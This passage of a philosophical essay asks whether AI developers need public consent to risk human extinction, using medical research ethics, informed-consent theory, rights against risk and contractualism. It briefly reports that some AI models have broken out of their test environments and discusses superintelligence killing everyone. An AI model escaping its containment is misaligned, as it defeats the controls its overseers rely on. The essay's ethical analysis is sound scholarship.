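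The department was also the main sponsor of the experiments it was judging. Lipsitch and Galvani want an impartial assessment, as part of an international discussion that isn't dominated by the people who do and fund the research. Because flu crosses borders, they also want countries to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Of the four medical cases here, this is the most like advanced AI, because an accident could affect people anywhere and those who want to do the work have a large say in whether it is safe enough.

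### Animal organs in human patients

Xenotransplantation means transplanting animal organs or tissue into people. The patient can consent to the operation and to the risk that her body rejects the organ. But the organ might also carry an animal virus that adapts to humans, spreads to her family and starts an epidemic. On Healey's account of consent, her consent releases the surgeon only from duties to her. She may also judge the risk to others poorly, because someone dying of organ failure has a strong reason to accept an unknown danger and her neighbours don't.

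Under Australia's national guidelines, which SACHRP quotes, a research ethics committee must consider how much is unknown about the risks and whether the research should go ahead, given the "potential for catastrophic harm". So only the patient gives consent, and the committee decides on behalf of her contacts and the wider public.

Some writers want the public to have a say before a project goes ahead. Steel notes that the literature on xenotransplantation raises community consent as a possible answer to the risk of an epidemic. Darryl Macer goes further in the related case of genetically modified insects, calling for consent from anyone their release might affect. Under Macer's version a single refusal could block the project, while a community as a whole could at least reach a decision. Steel thinks communities in democracies already make such decisions through their laws and regulators,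 and that a researcher who follows the rules therefore has the community's permission. Group consent of any kind raises the question of whether a majority can give permission for people who voted against it. An epidemic adds another problem, because the virus could spread to countries whose people had no part in the decision.

### Trials on whole communities

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole villages, schools or hospitals to different treatments. Suppose they add something to one village's water supply and compare its health with that of another village. They can ask each villager for permission to collect her medical data, but they can't usefully ask each one for consent to treat the water, since a single refusal would block the treatment for the whole village.

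*When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* bases consent on respect for persons, as the Belmont Report does, but lists respect for communities as a separate principle. Before asking for consent, researchers have to decide who their subjects are. In 2016 the US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) recommended counting as subjects both the people whose data researchers collect and the people who are only exposed to the treatment. If a review board decides that some exposed people aren't subjects, it should still consider the risks to them.

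This recommendation is probably the best precedent in medicine for counting members of the public as subjects of an AI experiment, because under it exposure alone can make someone a subject. But researchers treat the village's water to find out what the treatment does to the village, whereas AI companies aren't exposing people to a risk of extinction to find out what happens to them.

Steel discusses a cluster randomised trial in Burkina Faso of roof coatings meant to keep houses cooler. He uses it to ask what researchers should do where no government can legitimately speak for a community, and compares the community to an unconscious patient with no known relatives. If the patient may wake in a few hours and the choice depends heavily on her values, her doctors should wait. If waiting would harm her and almost anyone would want the treatment, they should go ahead. Hardly anyone wants a dangerously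 hot house, so Steel thinks researchers could test cool roofs even where nobody can give the community's permission.

Steel says that when researchers can't tell whether a fair democratic process would approve their work, this counts strongly against proceeding. AI developers are surely in that position. The Pew survey that Torres cites gives them little reason to be confident that Americans would approve of building superintelligence. But Steel would apply this test only where existing institutions can't give permission, and he thinks even flawed democracies usually can.

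### Patients who cannot be asked

Researchers may want to include an unconscious accident victim in a trial of emergency treatments. She would be a research subject in the full sense, and nobody could get her consent in time. US regulations allow some emergency research without individual consent when getting it isn't feasible, but they require researchers to consult the community beforehand.

As Steel describes this consultation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects researchers to inform the community and take its views into account, but doesn't require them to do what the community wants. Researchers don't ask the patient at all. David Buchanan, writing about public health research, thinks communities should have a right to decide whether to take part, which this procedure doesn't give them.

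Unlike the accident victim, most of the people at risk from AI can answer. An AI company might still say that consent from eight billion people is impracticable, but the difficulty would come from their number. Steel also points out that researchers may never skip consent on the grounds that a study is valuable and everyone would refuse to join it. A company that avoided asking the public because it expected to hear "no" could not use this exception.

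### Where people exposed to AI risk belong

A person can be a research subject in one respect and a bystander in another. When a company experiments on chatbot users, they are much like research subjects, and it is reasonable to say the company should get their consent. But people are bystanders to the risk of extinction, because the company's work doesn't depend on endangering them. If everyone in Peru moved to Mars, work on superintelligence could continue as before, and the Peruvians would be safer, at least if the AI couldn't reach Mars.

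A critic could answer that AI companies do use people, because they train their models on what millions of people have written. That may well require permission, but only to use the writing. Superintelligence is just as dangerous to someone who has never written anything or used a chatbot, so nearly everyone is a bystander with respect to that danger.

This weakens the claim that medical ethics requires everyone's consent to AI development, but it doesn't show that medical ethics would allow that development to continue. A heart patient can agree to an operation with a 5% risk of death, but the Zika panel would have allowed only a near-zero risk to people who couldn't agree. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, AI companies are nowhere near meeting that standard. The panel's standard isn't a general rule of US law, and a defender of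 AI development could argue that larger benefits justify a larger risk to bystanders. They would then have to show that the benefits are large enough and that there is no safer way to get them, as Lipsitch and Galvani demand of virus research.

A critic can also reply that the ordinary rules for bystanders depend on risks being small and contained. SACHRP tells review boards to concentrate on harms that follow directly from a study, and under federal regulations boards should ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what it discovers. Extinction caused by an AI system built years later, using today's research, would probably count as a long-range effect. SACHRP also defines the people it wants to protect as living individuals, which leaves out future generations. Finally, the system relies on someone being left to put things right. The government could pay the families of the Tuskegee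 men, but human extinction would leave nobody to give or receive compensation.

The lack of a consent requirement for bystanders is weak evidence that companies may risk everyone's life without asking, because the rules were written for risks such as infection in a household or damage to a neighbourhood's reputation. But if the rules don't fit extinction, a critic of the companies can't rely on them either, and has to argue directly that people have a right to refuse a risk this large. Steel's argument against a general right to refuse risks doesn't rule that out, because his examples, a noisy neighbour and a driver passing pedestrians, involve only small risks and burdens.

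## Can anyone be informed enough to accept an unknown chance of extinction?

People can usually waive their rights, so even if everyone has a right to refuse a risk of extinction, an AI company could ask them to waive it. In a 2024 interview, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes building superintelligence as "an experiment on 8 billion humans without their consent" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He adds that people couldn't give informed consent even if they wanted to, because they don't understand what they would be agreeing to. If he is right, no consent form or public information campaign would help.

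### Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system smarter than humans will do to achieve its goals, even if we know those goals. His proof is that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Similarly, the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make next, only that it would try to win.

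This proves less than Yampolskiy needs. A heart patient can't predict her surgeon's every cut either, but she can still consent because she knows what he is trying to do and roughly how often his patients die. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to make better-than-random predictions about superintelligence, and he quotes two writers who expect to predict a good deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests working out what its creators will value, since they could shape its values and it would then shape the world to match. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities. Neither suggestion would reassure someone deciding whether to consent, because critics doubt that the creators can give the system their values, and the laws of physics still allow a great many ways of killing everyone.

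Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 99.99% or higher. This prediction is consistent with his proof, because a beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict how she will lose but can be nearly certain that she will. But anyone who believed him would know the most important fact about superintelligence, which is that it would almost certainly kill them, so their consent would be informed even if it might be foolish.

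So consent is a problem mostly because people don't know how likely superintelligence is to kill them, and the proof doesn't address that. Yampolskiy's later article, *On monitorability of AI* (2024), does more to support his case. In it he argues that developers can predict general trends but cannot reliably foresee some of an AI system's abilities before they appear. A company that can't say what its next model will be able to do will struggle to say how dangerous that model will be.

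### How much does a person have to understand?

Demanding accounts of consent require a person to understand every fact about a proposal that bears on her interests, or every fact that would sway her decision. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* tests both versions on an invented patient, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins a Phase 1 trial (the earliest stage of testing in people) of an experimental vaccine. His doctor tells him about two risks and warns that there may be others. There are two more, which no scientist has thought of. Miguel's consent is invalid on both versions, because he doesn't know about risks that matter to him. But we often agree to things with unknown risks, and if this kind of ignorance voided consent, nobody could validly consent to anything.

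The paper defends a minimal account instead. Miguel has to understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to permit. He doesn't have to understand the risks, but his doctor must still disclose any she has reason to think would matter to him. In another version of the case, she hides a third risk from him, and his consent is invalid because she has taken control of his decision. If neither of them had known about the risk, his consent would have been valid, even though he would have understood just as little.

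The minimal account is probably less convenient for AI companies than it looks. Almost anyone can understand that a company wants to build a machine much smarter than people, but even a minimal account probably requires a person to know that the machine might kill her. To know what she is permitting, she has to know which of her rights she is giving up. Here, that is the right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death, and she doesn't know she is giving it up if she has no idea that the machine is dangerous.

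Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, takes a middle position. He imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed, and a medic who doesn't speak his language. Moving him carries a 50% risk of paralysis. If they wait for engineers, who could free him safely, the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing and killing him first. She could also prop up the shelter with a beam, but this would crush his foot. She gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. The medic has explained as much as she can, but Dougherty thinks the refugee's consent is invalid because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. A thumbs-down could have counted for more, since refusing takes less understanding than consenting.

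On this account, people have to know that the major risks and benefits exist, roughly how large they are, and what the alternatives are, but not how the harm would happen. A patient who can't follow an explanation of a side effect can still accept the risk if she knows how likely and how bad the side effect is. This answers much of Yampolskiy's argument, because a person could accept a risk from superintelligence without knowing whether the superintelligence would kill her with a virus or with something no human has thought of, though she would still need a rough idea of the odds.

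If nobody can tell people how likely extinction is, Dougherty's account may make valid consent impossible. He says that a medic who can't get valid consent from a refugee should do whatever is best for the refugee. An AI company might claim the same permission to act on everyone's behalf. But the refugee is in danger whatever the medic does, and the medic has no time to find an interpreter. If superintelligence is delayed, people might also die of diseases it would have cured, but the companies could use the delay to learn more about the risk and tell people what they find.

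### Agreeing to something nobody has specified

Some researchers ask people to accept even more uncertainty than Miguel faces. When a patient gives broad consent, she lets a tissue bank store a sample and use it in studies that nobody has designed yet. She can't know what researchers will look for in 20 years. Her consent can still be valid if the bank admits this, tells her what kinds of research it allows, and explains who will approve each study.

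In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues that people always consent to an act under some description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to the act's implications, consequences or more specific features. If a man agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, he has not agreed to receive the bad news. A tissue donor who agrees to "medical research" may not have agreed to a particular study that she would find repugnant. In the same way, someone who agrees to "more capable AI", or even to "a technology with serious risks", has not agreed to a chance of human extinction, so a company that wants consent to that chance has to mention extinction.

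Taken strictly, O'Neill's point would undermine most consent, because every act has features that nobody mentions. She largely accepts this, and concludes that consent can justify much less than bioethicists suppose. Dougherty suggests a less strict view. Suppose Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, without saying how, and Cameron agrees. Cameron has probably consented to anything people ordinarily mean by a surprise, which doesn't include a punch. Broad consent seems to work the same way, covering the kinds of study that a donor could have had in mind, even though she never considered any of them individually.

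Dougherty is less sure about a surprise that Cameron could not have imagined, such as Taylor stroking a tendon in a way that makes Cameron's fingers curl up. A superintelligence might bring about many such changes. Yampolskiy compares us to squirrels trying to list the ways that humans could kill them. But extinction is easy to imagine because people know what it is to die, so they may be better able to consent to a risk of extinction than to some of the futures where they survive.

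O'Neill doesn't think longer forms would help, since consent obtained by overwhelming people with information justifies nothing. She suggests asking for consent in two stages. The public would first consent to a system for handling genetic data, and each person would then give a more limited consent to particular uses of their own data. Iceland's genetic database used such a process, although critics objected to how its organisers ran the public stage. O'Neill also wants people to have easy ways to check what happens to their data and to hold those in charge accountable.

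These safeguards make it much more reasonable to agree to something vague. A donor who discovers that a tissue bank has broken its promises can complain, and Miguel can refuse the next injection. Miguel is also very ill and has almost run out of other treatments, so he has less to lose than a healthy person. Most people at risk from superintelligence are not in his position. They also couldn't complain or withdraw after it had killed them, so they would have to do their checking before anyone built it.

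### Which number goes on the consent form?

A person deciding whether to consent would have to make sense of disagreements about how large the risk is and whether people can control it. Fridman says that engineers who build the most advanced AI systems usually put the chance of AI killing everyone at between 1% and 20%, far below Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea that AI will destroy civilization, arguing that people build AI and therefore control its risks. Yampolskiy replies that developers no longer design these systems in detail. They give a model data and computing power, let it grow, and then test it to find out what it can do.

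A single figure summarizing expert estimates can mislead the person asked to consent. Suppose nine experts put the risk of extinction at 1% and a tenth puts it at 99.99%. The average is about 11%, which none of them believes. The median is 1%, which hides the fact that one of them expects everyone to die. Without lying, a company could make the risk look about eleven times smaller by reporting the median instead of the average.

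It would be more honest to tell people the whole range of estimates, including those of the company's own staff, and the main reasons for the disagreement. A company that privately believed the risk was 10%, but told people only about an outside expert's estimate of 1%, would be doing what Miguel's doctor does when she hides the third risk. If Coxon is right that AI executives use milder words with the press than in private, some of them may already be doing something like this.

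Some people could decide whether to accept the risk even if they were told only that their chance of dying is somewhere between nearly zero and nearly 100%. A woman who would refuse even a 1% risk can refuse without knowing which expert is right, unless she finds the near-zero estimates convincing. The disagreement matters most to someone who would accept a 2% risk but not a 10% risk, because she has to decide which experts to believe on a question they can't settle among themselves.

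On the minimal account, she could still accept the risk, knowing that nobody can tell her the odds. Dougherty's account suggests that she couldn't, because she doesn't know even roughly how large the risk is. But unlike his refugee, who doesn't know that being moved could paralyse him, she knows that she might die and that the odds are unknown. It seems that a competent adult who understood this could take the gamble with her own life.

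She would still have to trust whoever gave her the information. Dougherty limits the duty to disclose to what the discloser can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn him about dangers that nobody had discovered, but a researcher who did it in 2000 would have had that duty. This limit is fair to the earlier researcher, but an AI company largely decides how hard to look for dangers in its own models, and it shouldn't be able to shorten its list of warnings by doing fewer tests.

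The company also profits if people agree. So does a surgeon who charges for operations, but his patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who won't be paid for operating. Another AI company couldn't give an independent opinion, because it would want people to agree too. We also can't assume that the true risk is higher than the companies say, since some critics accuse them of exaggerating it to raise their valuations. Yampolskiy may have had a stake too, since he had a new book about the dangers of AI when he gave the interview. An independent body, like the one Lipsitch and Galvani want for virus research, would be a better source. It probably couldn't settle on one figure, but it could at least stop people with a stake in the answer from choosing which figures the public sees.

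### Does the argument rule out every new technology?

Yampolskiy asks Fridman whether we would let an inventor introduce the car if nobody had ever seen one and it would kill 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman puts the real number at 30,000 to 40,000 and thinks most people would consider the benefits worth the deaths. Yampolskiy answers that people need data to make this kind of comparison, and that nobody has it for superintelligence.

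But as Yampolskiy states it, the argument proves too much. If people can't consent to anything with unpredictable consequences, they could not have consented to cars, electricity or the internet, and they can't consent to getting married either. Nobody had much data on cars when the first ones went on sale, and their buyers could not have foreseen motorways, suburbs or climate change.

He could narrow the claim to say that ignorance rules out consent only when the worst outcome is total and permanent. Early car crashes killed a few people at a time, and everyone else could learn from them and demand better brakes, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The narrower claim lets people accept the unknown risks of early cars, but it doesn't easily explain why Miguel may accept unknown risks too, since his death would be total and permanent for him. Extinction is worse than Miguel's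 death because everyone else would die too. That is a very good reason not to let one person accept the gamble for everybody, but it has little to do with how well informed that person is.

Fridman instead replies that AI improves gradually, so people will be able to study each model and prepare for the dangers of the next. Yampolskiy objects that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that three harmless models make everyone too relaxed about releasing the fourth. There is now some evidence for both views. Companies have released far more capable models since 2024 without a catastrophe but, as Marks pointed out, some models have broken out of their test environments. If Fridman is right, people could learn enough about the next model to give informed consent to it. By O'Neill's reasoning, though, that consent wouldn't cover the model after it, so the company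 would have to ask again before training each new model.

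## Does each person have a veto over risks that others impose?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a patient's right to refuse treatment as a veto. This veto does little harm to anyone else, because an operation usually affects one person. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology. If everyone at risk from AI had the same veto, a single refusal would stop AI development for the whole world.

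### Hansson's three reasons

Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher whose argument Häggström accepts, made the general case against this in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). He argues that informed consent doesn't work for groups, for three reasons:

- Nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, so nobody knows whom to ask.
- It isn't realistic to give every affected person a veto.
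- Asking for consent directs attention to whether people will accept a finished proposal, when they should also have a part in working out the alternatives.

The difficulty of working out whom to ask mostly disappears when the risk is extinction, because everyone is in danger. A company planning a motorway, by contrast, has to guess how far the fumes will travel. Babies and people in comas couldn't answer, but proxies could answer for them, as they do in medicine.

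The worry about finished proposals fits AI very well. The question "Should we build superintelligence, yes or no?" leaves out options such as waiting ten years or building systems that only do medical research. This is a reason to ask people more questions, but it doesn't show that they shouldn't be able to say no. A surgeon who needs his patient's agreement has a reason to offer her an alternative if she dislikes his first suggestion.

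That leaves the veto, on which most of the argument depends. Hansson thinks consent may still work between a company and its individual customers or employees. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) applies this suggestion to nanomaterials, extremely small engineered particles whose hazards scientists still dispute. A shopper can choose not to buy a product that contains them. But the paper also points out that careful reflection can't make up for having no alternative. Chatbot users have no alternative to bearing the risk of extinction, since closing their accounts doesn't make them any safer from it.

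### How many people would refuse?

Suppose only one person in a million would refuse. With 8 billion people alive, that makes 8,000 refusals, and one would be enough to block the risk. If everyone decided independently, the chance of no refusals would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup>, a decimal with nearly 3,500 zeros before the first nonzero digit. For even a 50% chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be no more than about one in 11.5 billion.

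People may also refuse for reasons that have little to do with the danger. Some would refuse on religious grounds, some would misunderstand the question, and some would hold out for money. Requiring unanimity would therefore block even a perfectly safe project.

A critic of the AI companies might welcome this result. If a man wants to play Russian roulette on a whole city, he isn't allowed to go ahead just because getting everyone's permission is impossible. This reply seems right, so the arithmetic alone doesn't defeat the consent objection. To defeat it, a defender of the companies has to show that requiring everyone's permission would also forbid things that are plainly permissible.

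### The paralysis problem

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates a person's rights. If any chance is enough, a pedestrian's right not to be killed by a driver forbids him to drive in her town.

If each person had a veto over risks that others impose, everyone would block everyone else. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates", and philosophers call this the paralysis problem. In Hansson's example, one person could forbid another to heat her house with coal because the smoke adds slightly to his health risks. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, finds the same difficulty with making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

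The consent objection avoids the simplest form of the problem because it applies only to a serious risk of death. But its supporters still have to explain what makes a risk serious, or find some other difference between AI and driving. Rights theorists have proposed several solutions, mostly for risks from cars and factories.

### A limit on probability

One proposed solution is to give people a right only against risks above some limit, so that driving is allowed and Russian roulette is not. Nozick thought this didn't fit the tradition of rights he was working in, which holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since that tradition sets no minimum size for a harm, it would be odd to set a minimum probability. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* says that nobody has found a credible way to derive a limit, and that it is implausible to set one without considering the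 benefits. Holm (2016) concludes in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the limit lies.

For extinction, the exact limit may not matter much. Hansson reports that people who propose a level below which a lethal risk is of no concern usually choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that it is hard to find anyone who goes above 1 in 10,000. He is describing what people accept, which may not be what they ought to accept. Still, Hubinger estimates the risk from AI at more than 10% within a decade, which is over a thousand times the highest of these figures.

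It is also well above the limit of someone unusually willing to gamble. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest such risk a person would accept, puts his own at 2%. Aaronson argues that many other things threaten to wipe us out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that risk. But his accepting it doesn't release anyone from a duty to his neighbours.

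The repair works less well for smaller risks. In one of Smith's cases, a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. Each revolver has six chambers, so the stranger's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. A limit of 1 in 500,000 would allow this, although anyone who saw it could rightly use force to stop him.

Smith also discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy about a man disposing of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. A limit set between these two figures forbids the pond and allows the river, even though the chance of harming at least one person downstream is about 63%.

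Extinction is different from the river because everyone lives or dies together. If a project has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, the chance that it kills anyone is also only 1 in a million. By that measure it is much safer than the river, but if things go wrong, 8 billion people die. A limit on each person's risk doesn't reflect this, because a person's chance of dying is the same whether she would die alone or with everyone else. The limit also lets risks add up when many companies each stay just below it.

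Smith keeps the idea of a limit but bases it on whether the harm would need explaining. If a man's toaster killed his neighbour, we would want to know what had gone wrong, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If his revolver killed the stranger, nothing would need explaining, because the bullet had to be in one chamber or another. Smith thinks we have a right against harms of the second kind, which would be a normal result of the act, however improbable.

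On this view, whether AI developers violate people's rights depends on whether extinction would need a special explanation. Häggström might say it wouldn't, since he thinks a superintelligence could easily end up with goals that conflict with ours unless someone prevents this. Someone who expects AI systems to stay obedient would say that extinction, like the toaster fire, would need a special explanation. Smith's proposal therefore doesn't help people who disagree about AI to agree about rights. *Three conceptions of risk* rejects this kind of account, arguing that it deals badly with uncertainty and change, which are part of most decisions about risk.

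### Paying for the risk

McCarthy thinks that even the smallest imposed risk infringes a right, but that people may infringe rights when they have a good enough reason. For example, a man who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from someone else's large stockpile if there is no time to ask. Smith objects that wanting toast is not much of a reason, and that a right people may infringe for toast can't be worth much.

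Holm examines a related view, which adds that anyone who infringes a right owes compensation. This fits driving fairly well, because a driver's insurance pays the people he injures. It fails for extinction if payment comes afterwards, since nobody would be left to pay. Relying on later payment would also give companies a financial reason to prevent an accident that kills a thousand people, but no such reason to prevent one that kills everyone, because no court would be left to hear the claims.

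The company could instead pay everyone in advance. At $1,000 each, this would cost $8 trillion, and a woman who thought she had a 10% chance of dying within a decade might want much more. If she can refuse both the money and the risk, she has a veto again. Otherwise, the company is imposing the risk on her at a price it set. Drivers don't negotiate with pedestrians either, but a careful driver adds so little to anyone's risk that making pedestrians accept a set payment would be a small imposition.

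### Fair exchange of risks

In the same 2004 paper, Hansson proposes his own solution. He starts by presuming that each of us has a right not to have others expose us to risk, and asks what could override that right.

It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because then a factory could endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live far away. Nor can we require every risk to benefit the person who bears it. Hansson could then stop all strangers from driving around Stockholm, because their driving does nothing for him. But everyone can be better off if he and the strangers may expose each other to the risks of driving.

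People can also trade different kinds of risk. A woman who lives beside one factory may use products from a second, while someone who lives beside the second uses products from the first. Hansson also requires fairness, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside that society. His final rule is that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

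This approach allows driving without anyone's explicit consent. It also requires a company to justify the risk to each person, whereas under ordinary risk analysis the company only has to justify the total.

Superintelligence might benefit nearly everyone if it went well, but the exchange would be very one-sided. Drivers endanger one another, but a farmer in Malawi doesn't endanger an AI company in California to any similar degree. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, distinguishes the people who bear a risk from those who benefit and those who decide, and looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, including the developers, and many people might benefit from AI, but very few decide. A company could make the exchange fairer by sharing its profits with everyone, although this wouldn't give them any say in the decision.

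Another problem, which money can't solve, is that human extinction would end the exchange of risks and benefits before anyone could get back what they had lost. Over a lifetime, a person probably gains much more from cars, electricity and factories than she loses, and if one of them turns out worse than expected, people can change the rules. Someone who hates traffic can at least move to a quiet village, but nobody can move away from the risk of extinction. Hansson points out that good and bad luck tend to even out over many decisions, but that nothing evens out a nuclear war.

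So Hansson's rule doesn't strictly forbid a risk of extinction, but a company could satisfy it only by showing beforehand that the gamble was a good one for each person. This might be possible for a very small risk, but it is much harder to believe that a 10% risk is a good gamble for a healthy child.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject, also tries to avoid requiring actual permission. A driver doesn't have to ask pedestrians for permission, but his driving must be allowed by a principle that none of them could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* distinguishes two main ways to apply this to risk. The ex ante version considers each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and discounts her complaint according to how likely she is to be harmed.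 The ex post version considers the harm that people actually suffer.

Suppose a disease will leave each of a million children with a permanent limp. A vaccine would prevent this, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing each child. On the ex ante view, every child may well have good reason to accept the vaccine. But about ten of them will die, and on the ex post view each of those ten has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Korbinian Rüger also discusses a mass vaccination in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, and concludes that contractualists should prefer an amended ex post view. One objection to ex post views is that they may forbid too much, including aviation, since planes will eventually kill somebody on the ground.

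This dispute matters less for extinction. The two versions mostly disagree about cases like the vaccine, where we know that some people will die but not which ones. We don't know whether superintelligence will kill anyone. In a case like that, some people who favour the ex post view would discount complaints by their probability, which brings them close to the ex ante view.

A healthy woman of 30 could surely object to a principle that let a company expose her to a 10% chance of death by building superintelligence. But contractualists also have to consider the objections of people who would lose if the company stopped. Suppose a man of 60 has a fatal illness, and superintelligence would give him a 50% chance of a cure. If we compare only their chances of dying, his objection is stronger than hers, so contractualism doesn't automatically support the critics of AI.

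Contractualists who compare complaints one person at a time also have trouble taking account of how many people would die. This is one reason Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* connects the theory with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. A slight reduction in the risk of extinction does very little for any one person, while a mosquito net can do a lot for a particular child. By the same reasoning, a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone gives each person only a very weak complaint, although it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

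People also disagree about how much risk is reasonable. Hansson doubts that people bargaining over a social contract would all adopt the same rule for decisions under risk. A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right against a risk should vary with her attitude to risk. This idea is attractive when only one person is endangered. Among 8 billion people, though, the most cautious would have the strongest rights, and they would effectively regain a veto if nobody could override those rights.

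### Does a veto wrong the people who want AI?

If the 30-year-old has a veto over building superintelligence, she also decides for the 60-year-old, who may die because of her decision. He could ask why she should have a veto over the risk when he has none over the delay. They can't both have a veto, because then the company could neither build superintelligence nor refrain from building it. This is the symmetry objection. As Hansson notes, requiring actual consent isn't much help when every option carries risks and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks others want to impose.

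Some rights theorists give weight to both sides. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that an ethics of risk has to respect the rights of people who impose risks as well as those who bear them. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2020), Nozick held that a community may forbid people to enforce justice privately, because this endangers others, but must compensate them for the prohibition. Similarly, people who stop AI development might owe the sick man something, perhaps more money for ordinary research into his illness. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's treatment of risky acts "radically mistaken". Even if Nozick was right, the man might die before the research helped him.

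The usual reply to the symmetry objection is that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit him. If a company builds a superintelligence that kills the woman, the company has killed her, but if it builds nothing and the man dies, he dies of his illness. Most of us accept this difference when it comes to organ donation. A healthy person may keep both kidneys even if a stranger will die without one, and the stranger may not take one by force.

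But the woman is doing more than keeping something of her own. She would be stopping the man and the company, who both want to go ahead. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns can't excuse himself by saying he merely failed to help.

But his reason for holding the lifeguard back matters. If the only way to reach the swimmer in time was to drive a boat through a group of other swimmers, with a good chance of killing one of them, those swimmers could rightly block it. They would be protecting themselves from the rescue, and this seems to be the woman's position if the risk from AI is anywhere near 10%. If the boat would only splash them, or had a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting anybody, they would have to let it through. So the difference between harming and failing to benefit answers the symmetry objection when the risk is large, but it doesn't give anyone a veto over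 very small risks.

The reply is also weaker if Aaronson is right that AI might save us from other dangers. Suppose an asteroid has a 20% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If one person vetoes the deflection, she leaves everyone else with the 20% risk, which many of them would refuse if asked. Either way, people will face a risk of death that they haven't agreed to, so individual consent can't settle what to do.

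## Can a vote, or continued use, stand in for each person's consent?

If nobody can collect 8 billion signatures, a defender of the AI companies might say that people can consent in other ways. They might consent through their conduct, by using AI products or continuing to live under governments that allow AI development. Or they might consent collectively, through a vote that also binds the people who lose. Unlike hypothetical consent, both kinds of consent depend on something people actually do.

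### The man carried aboard asleep

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke tried to explain why people have to obey governments they never agreed to. He argued that anyone who enjoys part of a country's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as he enjoys it, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week or travels on the highway. A landowner who has consented only in this way can give up his land and join another country.

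David Hume thought that few people were really free to leave their country. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he asks whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has that choice. He compares this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, although he would have to jump into the sea and drown to escape it. Hume adds that staying can imply consent only if a person thinks he has a choice about whether to obey. In his view, most people think they were born owing obedience to their rulers, so it doesn't occur to them that they are agreeing to anything.

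Locke, who spent over five years in exile in the Netherlands, could answer that some people can choose to leave their country. When someone with money and friends abroad stays, perhaps that is some sign of consent. But this answer doesn't help an AI company, because an engineer who leaves California for Lisbon is in just as much danger from superintelligence as before. With respect to extinction, even the rich are like the passenger on Hume's ship, who has no safe way to leave.

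Locke's argument also covers too few people. It holds that a person accepts the government whose territory he uses. A farmer in Malawi uses no American roads, so he doesn't accept American AI policy by staying at home. The same is true of nearly everyone outside the United States, who make up about 96% of the people a superintelligence built there might kill.

### Does using a chatbot count?

The journalist Sigal Samuel gives three reasons to reject the claim, made by some people, that ChatGPT's 100 million users two months after launch prove the public has agreed to what AI companies are doing. Users often don't know the downsides of these systems, such as the energy they consume. Many people also use technology because they feel they have to, as Samuel does with the social network X because others in her profession expect it. And consenting to a particular AI product doesn't mean consenting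 to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

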